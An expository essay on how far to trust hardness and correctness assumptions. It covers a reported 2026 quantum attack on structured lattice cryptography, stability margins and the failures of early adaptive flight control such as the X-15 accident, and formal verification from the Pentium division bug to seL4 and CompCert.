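Regev's problem is called learning with errors. Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. Four times the first number plus seven times the second is 47, which leaves 13. The key's owner adds a small error of 1 and publishes 14. Twice the first plus nine times the second is 51, which leaves 0. This time the owner adds an error of −1 and publishes 16. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret with school algebra. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow during the algebra until they hide the answer. ML-KEM has at least 512 unknowns and works with remainders modulo 3,329.

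In the unstructured problem, 512 equations in 512 unknowns need 262,144 independent coefficients. ML-KEM's smallest version uses a structured form with only 1,024, and the rest are copies of these, shifted in position and sometimes with their signs changed. The structure makes ML-KEM much faster and its keys much smaller. Its smallest public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme that NIST did not select. Everyone understood that an attacker might exploit the structure, but the best practical attacks did not use it.

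Quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson recalls in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that he asked people at the time why they wanted to "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would avoid the risk. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

### The attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased versions of Claude, the company's AI model, produced the research, and that Anthropic sent drafts to the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks before publication. Some of those cryptographers belonged to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 people from universities and industry. The group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026)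 on the same day as the algorithm.

A structured lattice has a degree n, which is the size of each structured block, and a rank k, which depends on the number of blocks. CIRG gives the running time as roughly n raised to the product of log n and some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

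If c is the multiplier and logarithms are base 2, then log n is 8 at ML-KEM's degree of 256, and the cost is 256^(8c), or 2^(64c). Doubling the degree to 512 raises the cost to 2^(81c). The exponent grows by about a quarter, whereas it would roughly double against an exponential attack. Larger blocks would therefore add far less security than anyone relying on them had expected. This asymptotic result is serious. Before seeing the paper, Aaronson concluded that these problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers.

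In practice, the attack needs an enormous number of operations because c is large. If c were 1, the attack on ML-KEM would take 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. CIRG used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it needs, and found that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of either standard. That corresponds to a c of more than 15. Older attacks on ML-KEM need far fewer operations, and even those are far from feasible. Breaking RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography would take a much smaller quantum computer, so a user who delayed switching because of this result would be keeping the weaker system.

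ML-KEM and ML-DSA also gain strength by raising the rank, which is 2, 3 or 4 in the three versions of ML-KEM. They keep the degree at 256, since raising it would help the attacker, whereas the computation the attack needs rises steeply with rank. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes an update in which Aaronson says the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve how the attack scales with rank. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will extend to the standards.

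The institutions drew similar conclusions in different tones. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic told Reuters that its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits advised people already using the standards to do nothing for now. He thinks someone who rushes to change keys is more likely to lose data through a mistake than through this attack.

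All of them can be right, because they are judging two different assumptions. The assumption that structured lattices stay exponentially hard for quantum computers as the blocks grow gave the designs much of their theoretical appeal, and it is now known to be false. The assumption that breaking ML-KEM at its actual size takes more than 2^143 operations has not been refuted, and it never followed from the asymptotic one. Designers had set the key sizes by estimating how many operations the best attacks they knew would take.

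The episode strengthened the case for trusting unstructured lattices. Three further papers from Anthropic support their theoretical foundations, and the company reported that it had found no better attack on them, quantum or classical. CIRG counted both as meaningful evidence for the lattices' security. The theorems should remain useful evidence for longer than the failed search, whose value depends on how hard Anthropic tried.

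### Two older assumptions

A month earlier, two assumptions with long records had turned out to be false. Neither protects widely used encryption, but theorists trusted them for the same reason cryptographers trust lattice assumptions.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about n³ steps. Sorting the list and then, for each number, searching for a matching pair by moving inwards from both ends takes about n². The 3SUM hypothesis was that nobody could get the exponent below 2. All-pairs shortest paths is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. Textbook methods from around 1960 solve it in about n³ steps for n points, and a similar hypothesis was that nobody could get that exponent below 3. Researchers had used reductions from these two problems to argue that many others, in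 geometry, text processing and elsewhere, could not be solved much faster than by known methods either.

In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. Vassilevska Williams had done much to establish the shortest-paths hypothesis in work with Ryan Williams from 2010.

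No software will run faster as a result. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, and the new method's overhead would surely outweigh that saving. The old reductions are still correct, but they start from an assumption now known to be false, so they no longer give a reason to think the other problems need the full time.

Even the smallest improvement in an exponent refutes a hypothesis that it is exactly 2. An encryption standard needs a weaker claim, that breaking one particular key takes more computation than any attacker can manage, and this can remain true even if attacks improve considerably. Still, both hypotheses had resisted decades of work by strong researchers, and the failure of those attempts was the main evidence for them. The same was true of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly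 computers must solve logic puzzles. OpenAI has refuted it, and CIRG notes that the refutation has led to slightly faster classical attacks on structured lattices.

### What a record of survival is worth

The number of years a scheme has gone unbroken is, by itself, weak evidence that it will last. Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning about software gives a rough estimate. For an observer who starts from ignorance, a scheme that has survived t years has a t/(t + s) chance of surviving s more. In July 2022, SIKE was 11 years old, which gave it about a 35% chance of lasting another 20. Learning with errors is now 21 years old, so it would have about a 51% chance. Cryptographers know more about these problems than their ages, and most would call both figures too low.

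The formula also assumes that attackers work at a steady rate. If AI makes them ten times as productive, the 21 years count as 2.1 years at the new rate, and the chance of lasting another 20 falls to about 10%. The factor of ten is invented, but Aaronson describes a time in which decades of mathematical research happen in weeks, and a problem's record of resisting attack is weaker evidence of its hardness if most of that record predates such a time.

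HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, had passed two rounds of review in a later NIST process when an Anthropic model found a structural flaw in it. According to the website Live in the Future, the work took 60 hours and cost $100,000. The basic design of Classic McEliece dates from 1978, but in August 2026 four researchers found a quasi-polynomial way to tell its public keys from random noise, according to the security company Keyfactor. The finding has no immediate consequence for security, but the scheme's designers had wanted the keys to look random.

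Productive attackers also build up a new record faster. If a problem survives a year of work at ten times the old rate, that year counts as much as ten earlier ones. Others can use that record only if attackers report their failures. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each, since an outsider cannot otherwise tell a system that withstood attack from one that nobody attacked. Even with full reports, the attempts might not be independent, because a thousand copies of one AI model may all overlook the same idea, much as separately written programs can share a mistake.

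The old rule also assumed that a successful attacker would publish. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government and are withholding their methods.

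Neither company has said which systems are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues available the day before. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from official guidance that there may be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier, another security expert, had heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which need not mean that anyone can read messages. If so, an attack that needs no quantum computer has defeated a family of assumptions dating from 1985. Bellovin noticed that the guidance still accepts RSA with long enough keys, which suggests to him that nobody has made progress on factoring.

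The best evidence for a hardness assumption is still that it has survived attempts to break it. But who made those attempts, and how recently, now matters more, and users outside a few companies and agencies have lost much of their ability to find out.

### Planning to be wrong

Most of the advice after the November attack was about what to do if an assumption fails. CIRG recommended choosing the highest security level an application can support, which for ML-KEM means a higher rank. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both.

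Hybrids have already proved useful. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic together with an elliptic curve, so the 2022 attack on SIKE did not by itself expose those messages. Hybrids help most if their two halves fail independently, which is as hard to establish here as it was for software. CIRG therefore wants the halves to come from different mathematics. Many websites now pair ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. Within a single week, researchers weakened the theory behind ML-KEM and reports cast doubt on some 256-bit curves.

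The panel also wants systems whose parts engineers can replace quickly. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines this as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and keeping everything running. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and to change after new discoveries, rather than on the absence of attacks. Her criterion is easier to check than hardness because an organisation can rehearse a replacement and time it.

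Replacing cryptographic schemes is slow, however. In 2005 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves. Ten years later some still had not moved, and the NSA told them not to spend much on doing so because post-quantum schemes were coming. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, has now changed its deadline for a complete switch to post-quantum schemes from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027. Even a fast switch may come too late for the NSA, which according to Bellovin has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more.

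Replacing a broken scheme quickly also requires an approved alternative. NIST took almost eight years to go from its call for proposals to its first standards, which is far too long if the search begins only after a scheme is broken. CIRG therefore urged standards bodies to approve more schemes of varied design in advance, even if some are less efficient. HQC is a first step, but it too uses repeating structure to keep its keys small.

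## Control theory: stability margins and the failure of early adaptive control

Control engineers design the automatic systems that steer aircraft and regulate power stations. Since the 1930s, they have been able to measure how far a finished machine is from one common kind of failure, whereas cryptographers cannot measure how close someone is to breaking a cipher. Control engineers have still trusted some proofs too early, usually because the underlying theory did not include a measure of this distance from failure.

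### Why feedback goes wrong

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing and uses the measurement to correct it. On many steam engines, a governor did this with two heavy balls on a spinning shaft. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, they dropped and opened the valve again.

A system is stable if small disturbances die away and unstable if they grow. Instability usually comes from delay. Someone in an unfamiliar shower turns the tap towards hot, feels no change for a few seconds, turns it further and gets scalded, then turns it too far back. If they make small changes, they settle on a comfortable temperature, but if they make large ones, the water can swing between hot and cold indefinitely. The speed of an engine controlled by a governor often rose and fell in the same way.

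In "On Governors" (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell showed that an engine's stability depends on the coefficients of an equation derived from its laws of motion. For a cubic equation, s³ + as² + bs + c = 0 with positive coefficients, disturbances die away exactly when ab is greater than c. Edward Routh extended the rule to equations of higher degree in 1877. The rule is exact, but an engineer can use it only after writing down equations for the whole machine.

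### Measuring a loop

Long-distance telephone calls in the 1920s passed through many amplifiers in a row, and each one distorted the voice a little. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories thought of building an amplifier with far more gain than it needed and feeding part of its output back to oppose the input. If the amplifier multiplies a signal by 100,000 and a hundredth of the output is fed back, the whole circuit multiplies the signal by 100,000/(1 + 1,000), or 99.9. If the amplifier ages and loses half its gain, the circuit's gain falls only to 99.8. Åström's *The Feedback Amplifier* lists making good systems from bad components among the "amazing properties" of feedback.

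The new amplifiers sometimes howled, and their equations were too long for Routh's rule to help much. In 1932, Black's colleague Harry Nyquist published a test that didn't require equations. The engineer cuts the loop, feeds in a steady tone on one side of the cut, and compares it with what comes back on the other. A tone that returns half a cycle late is upside down, so subtracting it from the input reinforces the input. In most loops, if that tone also returns at least as strong as it went in, the oscillation sustains itself. Nyquist's full test also covers the exceptions, by plotting the returning tone at every frequency as a curve and counting how many times the curve circles a critical point.

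Hendrik Bode, also at Bell, popularised two measures of how far a loop is from that point. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's strength could grow before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra delay, in degrees of a 360-degree cycle, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where a tone returns at its original strength.

Both numbers describe the real machine, because a measurement on the finished loop includes every component between the two sides of the cut, even those nobody thought to model. The measurement therefore captures many effects that a calculation would miss. It works only if the machine is roughly linear, meaning that doubling the input roughly doubles the response.

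### An antenna

Suppose a motor turns an antenna, and the loop from a pointing error back to the measured angle has the formula k/(s(s + 1)(s + 2)). Each factor in the denominator represents a source of lag. The factor s is there because the motor's speed accumulates into an angle over time, and the other two are there because the motor and its amplifier respond slowly. The number k is how strongly the controller reacts to an error.

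To find the response to a tone of frequency ω, in radians per second, engineers replace s with iω. The three factors then delay the tone by 90°, arctan ω and arctan(ω/2), which add up to 180°, or half a cycle, when ω is √2. At that frequency the tone returns at k/(√2 × √3 × √6) = k/6 times its original strength, so the loop is stable only if k is below 6. Maxwell's rule gives the same limit, because the closed loop's equation is s³ + 3s² + 2s + k = 0 and the rule requires 3 × 2 to exceed k.

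If k is 2, the tone returns at a third of its strength, so the gain margin is 3. A tone with ω of about 0.75 returns at full strength, delayed by 147°. That leaves a phase margin of 33°, or about three quarters of a second of extra delay at this frequency.

Stein (2003) gives the standard military requirements for flight controls as a gain margin of 6 decibels and a phase margin of 45°. Six decibels is a factor of two, the same margin the footbridge had. The antenna loop meets the gain requirement but not the phase requirement, so its designer would have to lower k to about 1.3. Both requirements are conventions based on experience, and nobody claims they correspond to a particular failure rate. But a contractor and a buyer can agree on them in advance, and either can check whether the aircraft meets them.

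### An optimal controller with no margin

From about 1960, theorists worked out how to calculate optimal controllers. The designer of a linear-quadratic regulator chooses how to weight squared errors against squared control effort, then calculates the controller that minimises the weighted sum. These regulators also turned out to have excellent stability margins. The gain can fall by half or rise by any factor without causing instability, and the phase margin is at least 60°.

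The regulator requires the machine's full state, such as the position and velocity of every moving part, but sensors on real machines measure only some of it. Engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the machine alongside the real one and corrects the model's state with each measurement. The filter gives the best estimate of the state, and feeding this estimate to the regulator is provably still optimal.

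In 1978 John Doyle showed that the combination has no guaranteed margin. His example had two state variables, one control and one measurement. If the real actuator is m times as strong as the design assumes, the system is unstable when m is 1 + 1/(df) or more, where f is 2 + √(4 + q) and d is 2 + √(4 + σ). The designer sets q, the penalty on errors, and σ, the assumed size of random disturbances. If both are 60, then d and f are both 10, and an actuator 1% stronger than expected makes the system unstable. Increasing q and σ shrinks the margin towards zero, although engineers had often thought this made a design less sensitive.

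The optimality theorem was correct, but its model treated the actuator's strength as known exactly. The filter used that value to interpret every measurement, and the cost function included no penalty for errors in it. Doyle concluded that engineers using the modern method had to test the stability margins of each design, as engineers using classical methods did.

Theorists responded with robust control, which replaces the single model with a set of possible machines and requires a guarantee that covers all of them. For the antenna with k = 2, the closed loop's strongest response at any frequency is 1.84 times the command. The loop therefore stays stable for every machine whose response differs from the model's by less than 1/1.84, or 54%, at every frequency. This limit covers any combination of errors in strength and delay. An error in strength alone could reach 200%, tripling the response,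 but the worst combination makes the loop unstable at 54%.

Methods such as H-infinity control, which George Zames started in 1981, search for the controller that does best in the worst case across a set of possible machines. The guarantee still depends on the real machine being in that set. But engineers can test this by measuring how far the machine's response departs from the model's, whereas nobody could have confirmed that an actuator's strength was exactly as designed.

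### The X-29 and a warning

Stein worried that the new tools made it easier to overlook physical limits. His main example was the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable at low speeds that a pilot could not have flown it for long without automatic control. Several teams designed controllers for it with modern methods and discovered only late, after heated arguments, that the aircraft was almost too unstable to control with the hardware it had.

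They could have worked this out by hand from a result of Bode's. Feedback multiplies a disturbance by some factor at each frequency, and the designer wants this factor to be below one. Bode proved that the natural logarithm of the factor, integrated over all frequencies, is zero for a stable machine and π times the rate of divergence for an unstable one. Reducing disturbances at one frequency therefore means amplifying them at another.

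The X-29 diverged at a rate of 6 per second, so the total was about 18.8. Its structure and computers allowed accurate control only up to about 40 radians per second. If the designers spread the total evenly over this range, the logarithm of the amplification factor would average 0.47, and the controller would amplify every disturbance by a factor of 1.6 and reduce none. Adding the performance that the X-29 needed raised the factor to about 1.75, which corresponds to a phase margin of about 33°. A 45° margin would require a factor of 1.31 or less.

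No controller could have given the X-29 the stability margins the military required, so it flew under a special exemption. Engineers measured its margins in flight and found them very close to the prediction. By the formula for failure-free tests, its 374 flights without an accident show only that the failure rate was below about 1.2% per flight. But the people who granted the exemption knew how much margin they were giving up, which they could not have calculated from most of the theories behind other risky systems.

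In his lecture, first given in 1989, Stein warned that his field was coming to worship rigour at the expense of physical consequences. He said engineers who build dangerous systems cannot hide "under a cloak of mathematics". In February 1989, a prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter had crashed on landing. Its control surfaces could move only so fast, and the controller became unstable when it commanded faster movement. Stability margins measured with small signals do not cover this case, because a surface that has reached its top speed no longer responds in proportion to the command. Saab redesigned the controller but lost a second aircraft for similar reasons in August 1993, before succeeding with the next redesign.

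He also discussed Chernobyl, stressing that this interpretation of the accident was his own. The reactor was stable at full power and unstable at low power. A rule forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat, but no hardware enforced it. On the night of the 1986 accident, the operators ran the reactor at about 200 megawatts and switched off circuits that would have shut it down. A proof of stability that holds only within some operating range is of little use if nothing keeps the system in that range.

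### The X-15's adaptive controller

A controller with fixed settings works best on a machine that behaves much the same way all the time. Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings as they run. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces their history over seven decades. The X-15 rocket plane was an obvious candidate for adaptive control because it climbed above 350,000 feet, where moving the tail did almost nothing, and within minutes was back in air dense enough for the same movement to have a large effect.

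One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain until the aircraft began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. In Bode's terms, it aimed for a gain margin of about one, which is almost no margin, and relied on catching every oscillation in time. Its designers had tested it in simulators and on other aircraft but had no proof that it was stable.

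The X-15's adaptive controller worked well on most of its 65 flights. It met all its specifications in the acceptance tests, and NASA considered it better than the fixed controllers on the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because it damped the aircraft's swings earlier in the descent. But the gain often strayed from its target. Play in the mechanical linkages hid the small oscillations that the controller measured to set the gain, so the gain could stay at its maximum after the aircraft had returned to denser air and the tail surfaces had become effective again. If the tail surfaces then reached their top speed of 26° per second, they lagged behind their commands and the loop became unstable. Large signals could also drown out the oscillations, which made the controller raise the gain further. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, once after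 a fairly modest command from the pilot.

On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc in the thin air and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned sideways to its path and went into a spin near the top of its climb. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, came out of the spin half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller began to drive the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits as fast as they could move. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

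Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, attribute the break-up to the loads from this oscillation. They trace the start of the accident to the motor, which managers had never required to be tested for high altitude, rather than to the adaptive controller. Neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams that he might have control problems and false readings, and a ground controller told him he was in "real good shape" about half a minute before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues think he would very likely have survived if ground control had aborted the mission. The contributing factors they list include the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate and evidence that Adams forgot to disengage the controller when he switched to manual control.

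The original investigation board also speculated that Adams had vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected him during the climb or the experiments. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. Very few crewed vehicles have had one, so the lack of other fatal accidents is weak evidence about how safe these systems are.

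The oscillation was predictable. Jeb Orr, who took part in the later analysis, explained it with describing functions, an approximate pencil-and-paper method that existed before the X-15 flew. He told NASA (2015) that designers who rely only on simulation might miss it even today.

### Proofs of stability, and a counterexample

By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable. A typical design measures the error between the machine's output and that of an ideal model, and adjusts each gain at a rate proportional to that error times the signal the gain multiplies. The proofs showed that the error would shrink to zero from any starting point, even if the designer did not know the machine's coefficients. They seemed to provide the guarantee of stability that the X-15's adaptive controller had lacked.

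Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the proofs assumed the designer knew an upper limit on the number of lags in the machine, and exactly how many more lags it had than elements that speed up its response. Real machines always have additional fast lags, because metal bends and valves take time to open. The basic proofs also did not allow for persistent disturbances, such as the hum from mains electricity.

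The failure starts with the rule for adjusting the gain, which changes the gain in proportion to the product of the error and the signal. Suppose the error contains 0.1 sin ωt and the signal contains 2 sin ωt. Their product is 0.2 sin² ωt, which is never negative and averages 0.1. With an adaptation rate of one, the gain therefore rises by about 0.1 per second for as long as the error lasts. The drift stops in the proofs because the error dies out, but in a real machine a disturbance or an unmodelled lag can keep the error going, and the gain then drifts without limit.

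Whether the drift matters depends on the stability margin. In the best-known version of the counterexample, the designer believes the machine's response is 2/(s + 1). A machine with a single lag like this is stable under ordinary feedback at any gain, so the drift would be harmless. The real machine also has two much faster lags, which multiply the response by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). They make almost no difference to slow signals, but by Maxwell's rule the machine is now stable only at gains below about 17. A gain that rose from zero by 0.1 per second would pass that limit in under three minutes.

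Rohrs and colleagues found the same weakness in all the main types of algorithm they examined, and concluded that engineers could not use the published versions with confidence on real machines. The coauthors included Stein and Lena Valavani, who had helped write one of the original proofs. The paper had already caused years of argument when it appeared in print, and the journal published a commentary by Åström alongside it. Some adaptive controllers were nevertheless working in practice, and Rohrs and colleagues called for research into how these differed from the theoretical ones.

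### The repairs

The simplest repairs stop the drift directly. The controller can ignore errors smaller than some threshold, keep its gains within fixed limits, or add a leak that makes them decay slowly toward zero. In the example above, if the gain also loses a tenth of its value every second, it levels off at 1 and never gets near 17. Each repair has a drawback. A threshold helps only if the designer knows how large the disturbances are, and a leak pulls the gain away from its correct value even when there are no disturbances.

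Another approach was to keep the machine's inputs varied enough for the controller to learn the right settings. The adaptive system can then tolerate some modelling error, but Rohrs and colleagues warned that it might be an extremely small amount, and that the variation had to be mostly at low frequencies, where the model was accurate. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) studied controllers that adapt slowly, using a criterion for when they stay stable. They noted that small unmodelled lags could violate a central condition of the older proofs.

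These results made adaptive control researchers more careful, though they can still claim more than their models support. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the 1967 accident and replaced the MH-96 with what they called a "provably correct" adaptive controller. It recovered from the simulated failure, and they wrote that with such a design all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe.

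The simulation does not support such a strong conclusion, though the proof may well hold for the simulated aircraft. Dydek and colleagues represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of control on one side of the tail, which was only their guess at its effect, and their model could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. They also neglected the dynamics of the sensors that measured the aircraft's rotation. Their controller uses the angles at which air meets the aircraft, but according to the 1971 NASA report, the X-15's readings of those angles were unreliable at high altitude.

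### What can fly today

Measuring stability margins by feeding tones into the loop does not carry over to a controller that keeps adapting. An adaptive loop is nonlinear, and its stability depends on the signals that pass through it. The test tones may change the controller's gains, and the measured margins hold only for the settings at the time of the test.

Stein also described how adaptation interferes with redundancy. Even very good electronics fail about once every 1,000 to 10,000 hours, so critical flight controls use several copies of the computer and switch off any copy that disagrees with the rest. If each copy adapts to its own noisy sensors, their settings drift apart randomly, and eventually a healthy copy disagrees enough to be switched off, whatever the threshold. Engineers can force the copies to share identical data, but then a single design error can make them all fail.

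Regulators have treated frozen and adapting controllers differently. The 2024 AI roadmap from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, distinguishes systems that stop learning before release from those that keep learning in service. The 2024 guidance from EASA, its European counterpart, did not cover learning in service, and in November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed rules for trustworthy AI. At that point neither agency had an established route for certifying a primary flight control that learns as it flies. A frozen neural network is easier to assess because engineers can measure its margins around any flight condition. But it may respond very differently in conditions they did not test, and proofs about its software do not establish how the aircraft will behave. In 2023, learned controllers flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots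 on board who could take over.

The most telling example of adaptive control's acceptance is its use on NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for the agency's crewed Moon missions. A review of launches from 1990 to 2002 suggested that better guidance and control might have mitigated over 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction, so NASA added a simple adaptive part to a conventional fixed controller. This part raises the gain when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and lowers it when unwanted oscillations appear. Its designers tied it directly to the classical margins. In 2013 NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories while imitating the rocket's slower motion. With so few trials, confidence in the controller has to come mostly from the margins. The rocket first flew, without a crew, in November 2022.

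## Formal verification: from disputed proofs to verified kernels and compilers

Control engineers can accept an imperfect model because a stability margin absorbs some of the error, but programs rarely have such a margin. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program, circuit or design meets its specification, covers every possible input. Computer scientists were proposing it as a way to make software reliable by the late 1960s, but verifying a practical operating system kernel took about forty years.

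### A sorting routine

Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Her specification requires each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. Her program starts with an empty list and inserts the numbers one at a time, each just before the first larger number. The proof starts from the fact that an empty list is sorted. Inserting a number this way into a sorted list leaves it sorted, so the list is still sorted after any number of insertions. A proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, can confirm this for lists of every length.

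The checker would also accept a proof for a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix this, since a program could turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If every number in the output must also appear in the input, 1, 1, 1 still passes. The specification has to require that each number appear exactly as often in the output as in the input.

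The proof can also have a model gap. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* proves binary search, a fast way to find an item in a sorted list, correct on the assumption that integers can grow without limit. The method finds the middle of the list by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that Java's version, which he had written, failed on lists of more than about a billion items because the sum was larger than the biggest number the program could store. The bug had been in Java for about nine years.

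### Early objections

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued against the whole idea of formally verifying programs. They said mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, looked for holes, simplified it and used the result in their own work. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull. They also doubted that methods which worked on textbook algorithms would extend to real systems, whose specifications could be as long and complicated as the programs.

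Proof checkers answer part of this objection, because they check every step of a proof, however long or tedious it is. But they can't check whether a specification matches what its author wanted, so people still have to read it.

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection. He argued that a running program is a physical process, and that a proof can establish only how an abstract machine would behave. Only observation can show whether a real computer behaves like the abstract one. Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to denounce the article as irresponsible and dangerous. Fetzer was right about the logic, and many of his opponents said they had never claimed otherwise. Beam theory likewise cannot prove how a real footbridge will behave, but engineers still find it useful.

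A dispute over VIPER, a British microprocessor, soon showed that the distinction could matter commercially. A Ministry of Defence laboratory had designed the chip for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised a mathematical proof that the design was correct. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, had used a proof checker to connect the chip's top-level specification to a more detailed description, but had only partly finished the next step down. Below that, the designers relied on simulation and informal argument. Cohn warned that people could read too much into the word "verified". A review for NASA found thorough simulation and informal checking but no complete formal proof.

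Charter Technologies, which had bought a licence to sell VIPER products, sued the ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting the chip. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely traced an error in his calculations to Intel's new Pentium chip, which sometimes divided incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374. The chip used a table to choose each digit of a quotient, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Intel estimated that about one in nine billion random divisions would be wrong, and that an ordinary user would see an error once in 27,000 years. Customers demanded replacements anyway, and Intel took a charge of $475 million.

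To be 99% sure of catching such a fault, a tester needs about 41 billion random divisions. A finished Pentium could do that in less than a day, but Intel needed to find the fault before manufacturing, when the chip existed only as a simulation that ran thousands of times slower. Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers is infeasible at any speed, since there are 2^128 pairs.

Division also suited formal verification because it had an undisputed specification, a published standard that defines the correct answer to the last bit. Intel's rival AMD commissioned a machine-checked proof of the division routine for its next processor, and Intel built up its own verification teams. In 2009 Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported that Intel had used formal verification as the main check on the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out instructions, and had entirely dropped the usual coverage-driven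 testing there. The project took about 20 person-years. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, that is $5 million, or about 1% of what the Pentium bug cost. Intel's decision is good evidence that the method was mature for this purpose, because the company would have to pay for any mistake.

### seL4

An operating system's kernel controls every other program on the machine, so one bug in it can defeat all the machine's protections. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the jobs that need full control of the hardware. A team in Australia designed seL4 and its proof together, and announced in 2009 that they had proved the C code met its specification for every input. They listed the parts they had assumed were correct, including the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware.

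*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of C and 480,000 lines of proof. The team spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine on the tools. The proof took this much work partly because nobody can define a correct microkernel concisely. The kernel passes a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, about 10% more than an unverified competitor, so the proof did not make it impractically slow.

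Gerwin Klein, who led the verification, and his colleagues reported finding 16 defects in the C code through testing before they began to verify it, and another 144 through verification. Later the team proved that the compiled program behaves as the C code requires, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

The seL4 proof still assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. seL4 was vulnerable on those processors, and its developers had to add a workaround. As with SSH, the theorem remained true. But the seL4 team had stated the hardware assumption years earlier, so the kernel's users could quickly work out whether the flaw affected them.

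### Testing a verified compiler

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an error in it can make a correct program run incorrectly. Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source code. Its specification is short, unlike seL4's. But its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

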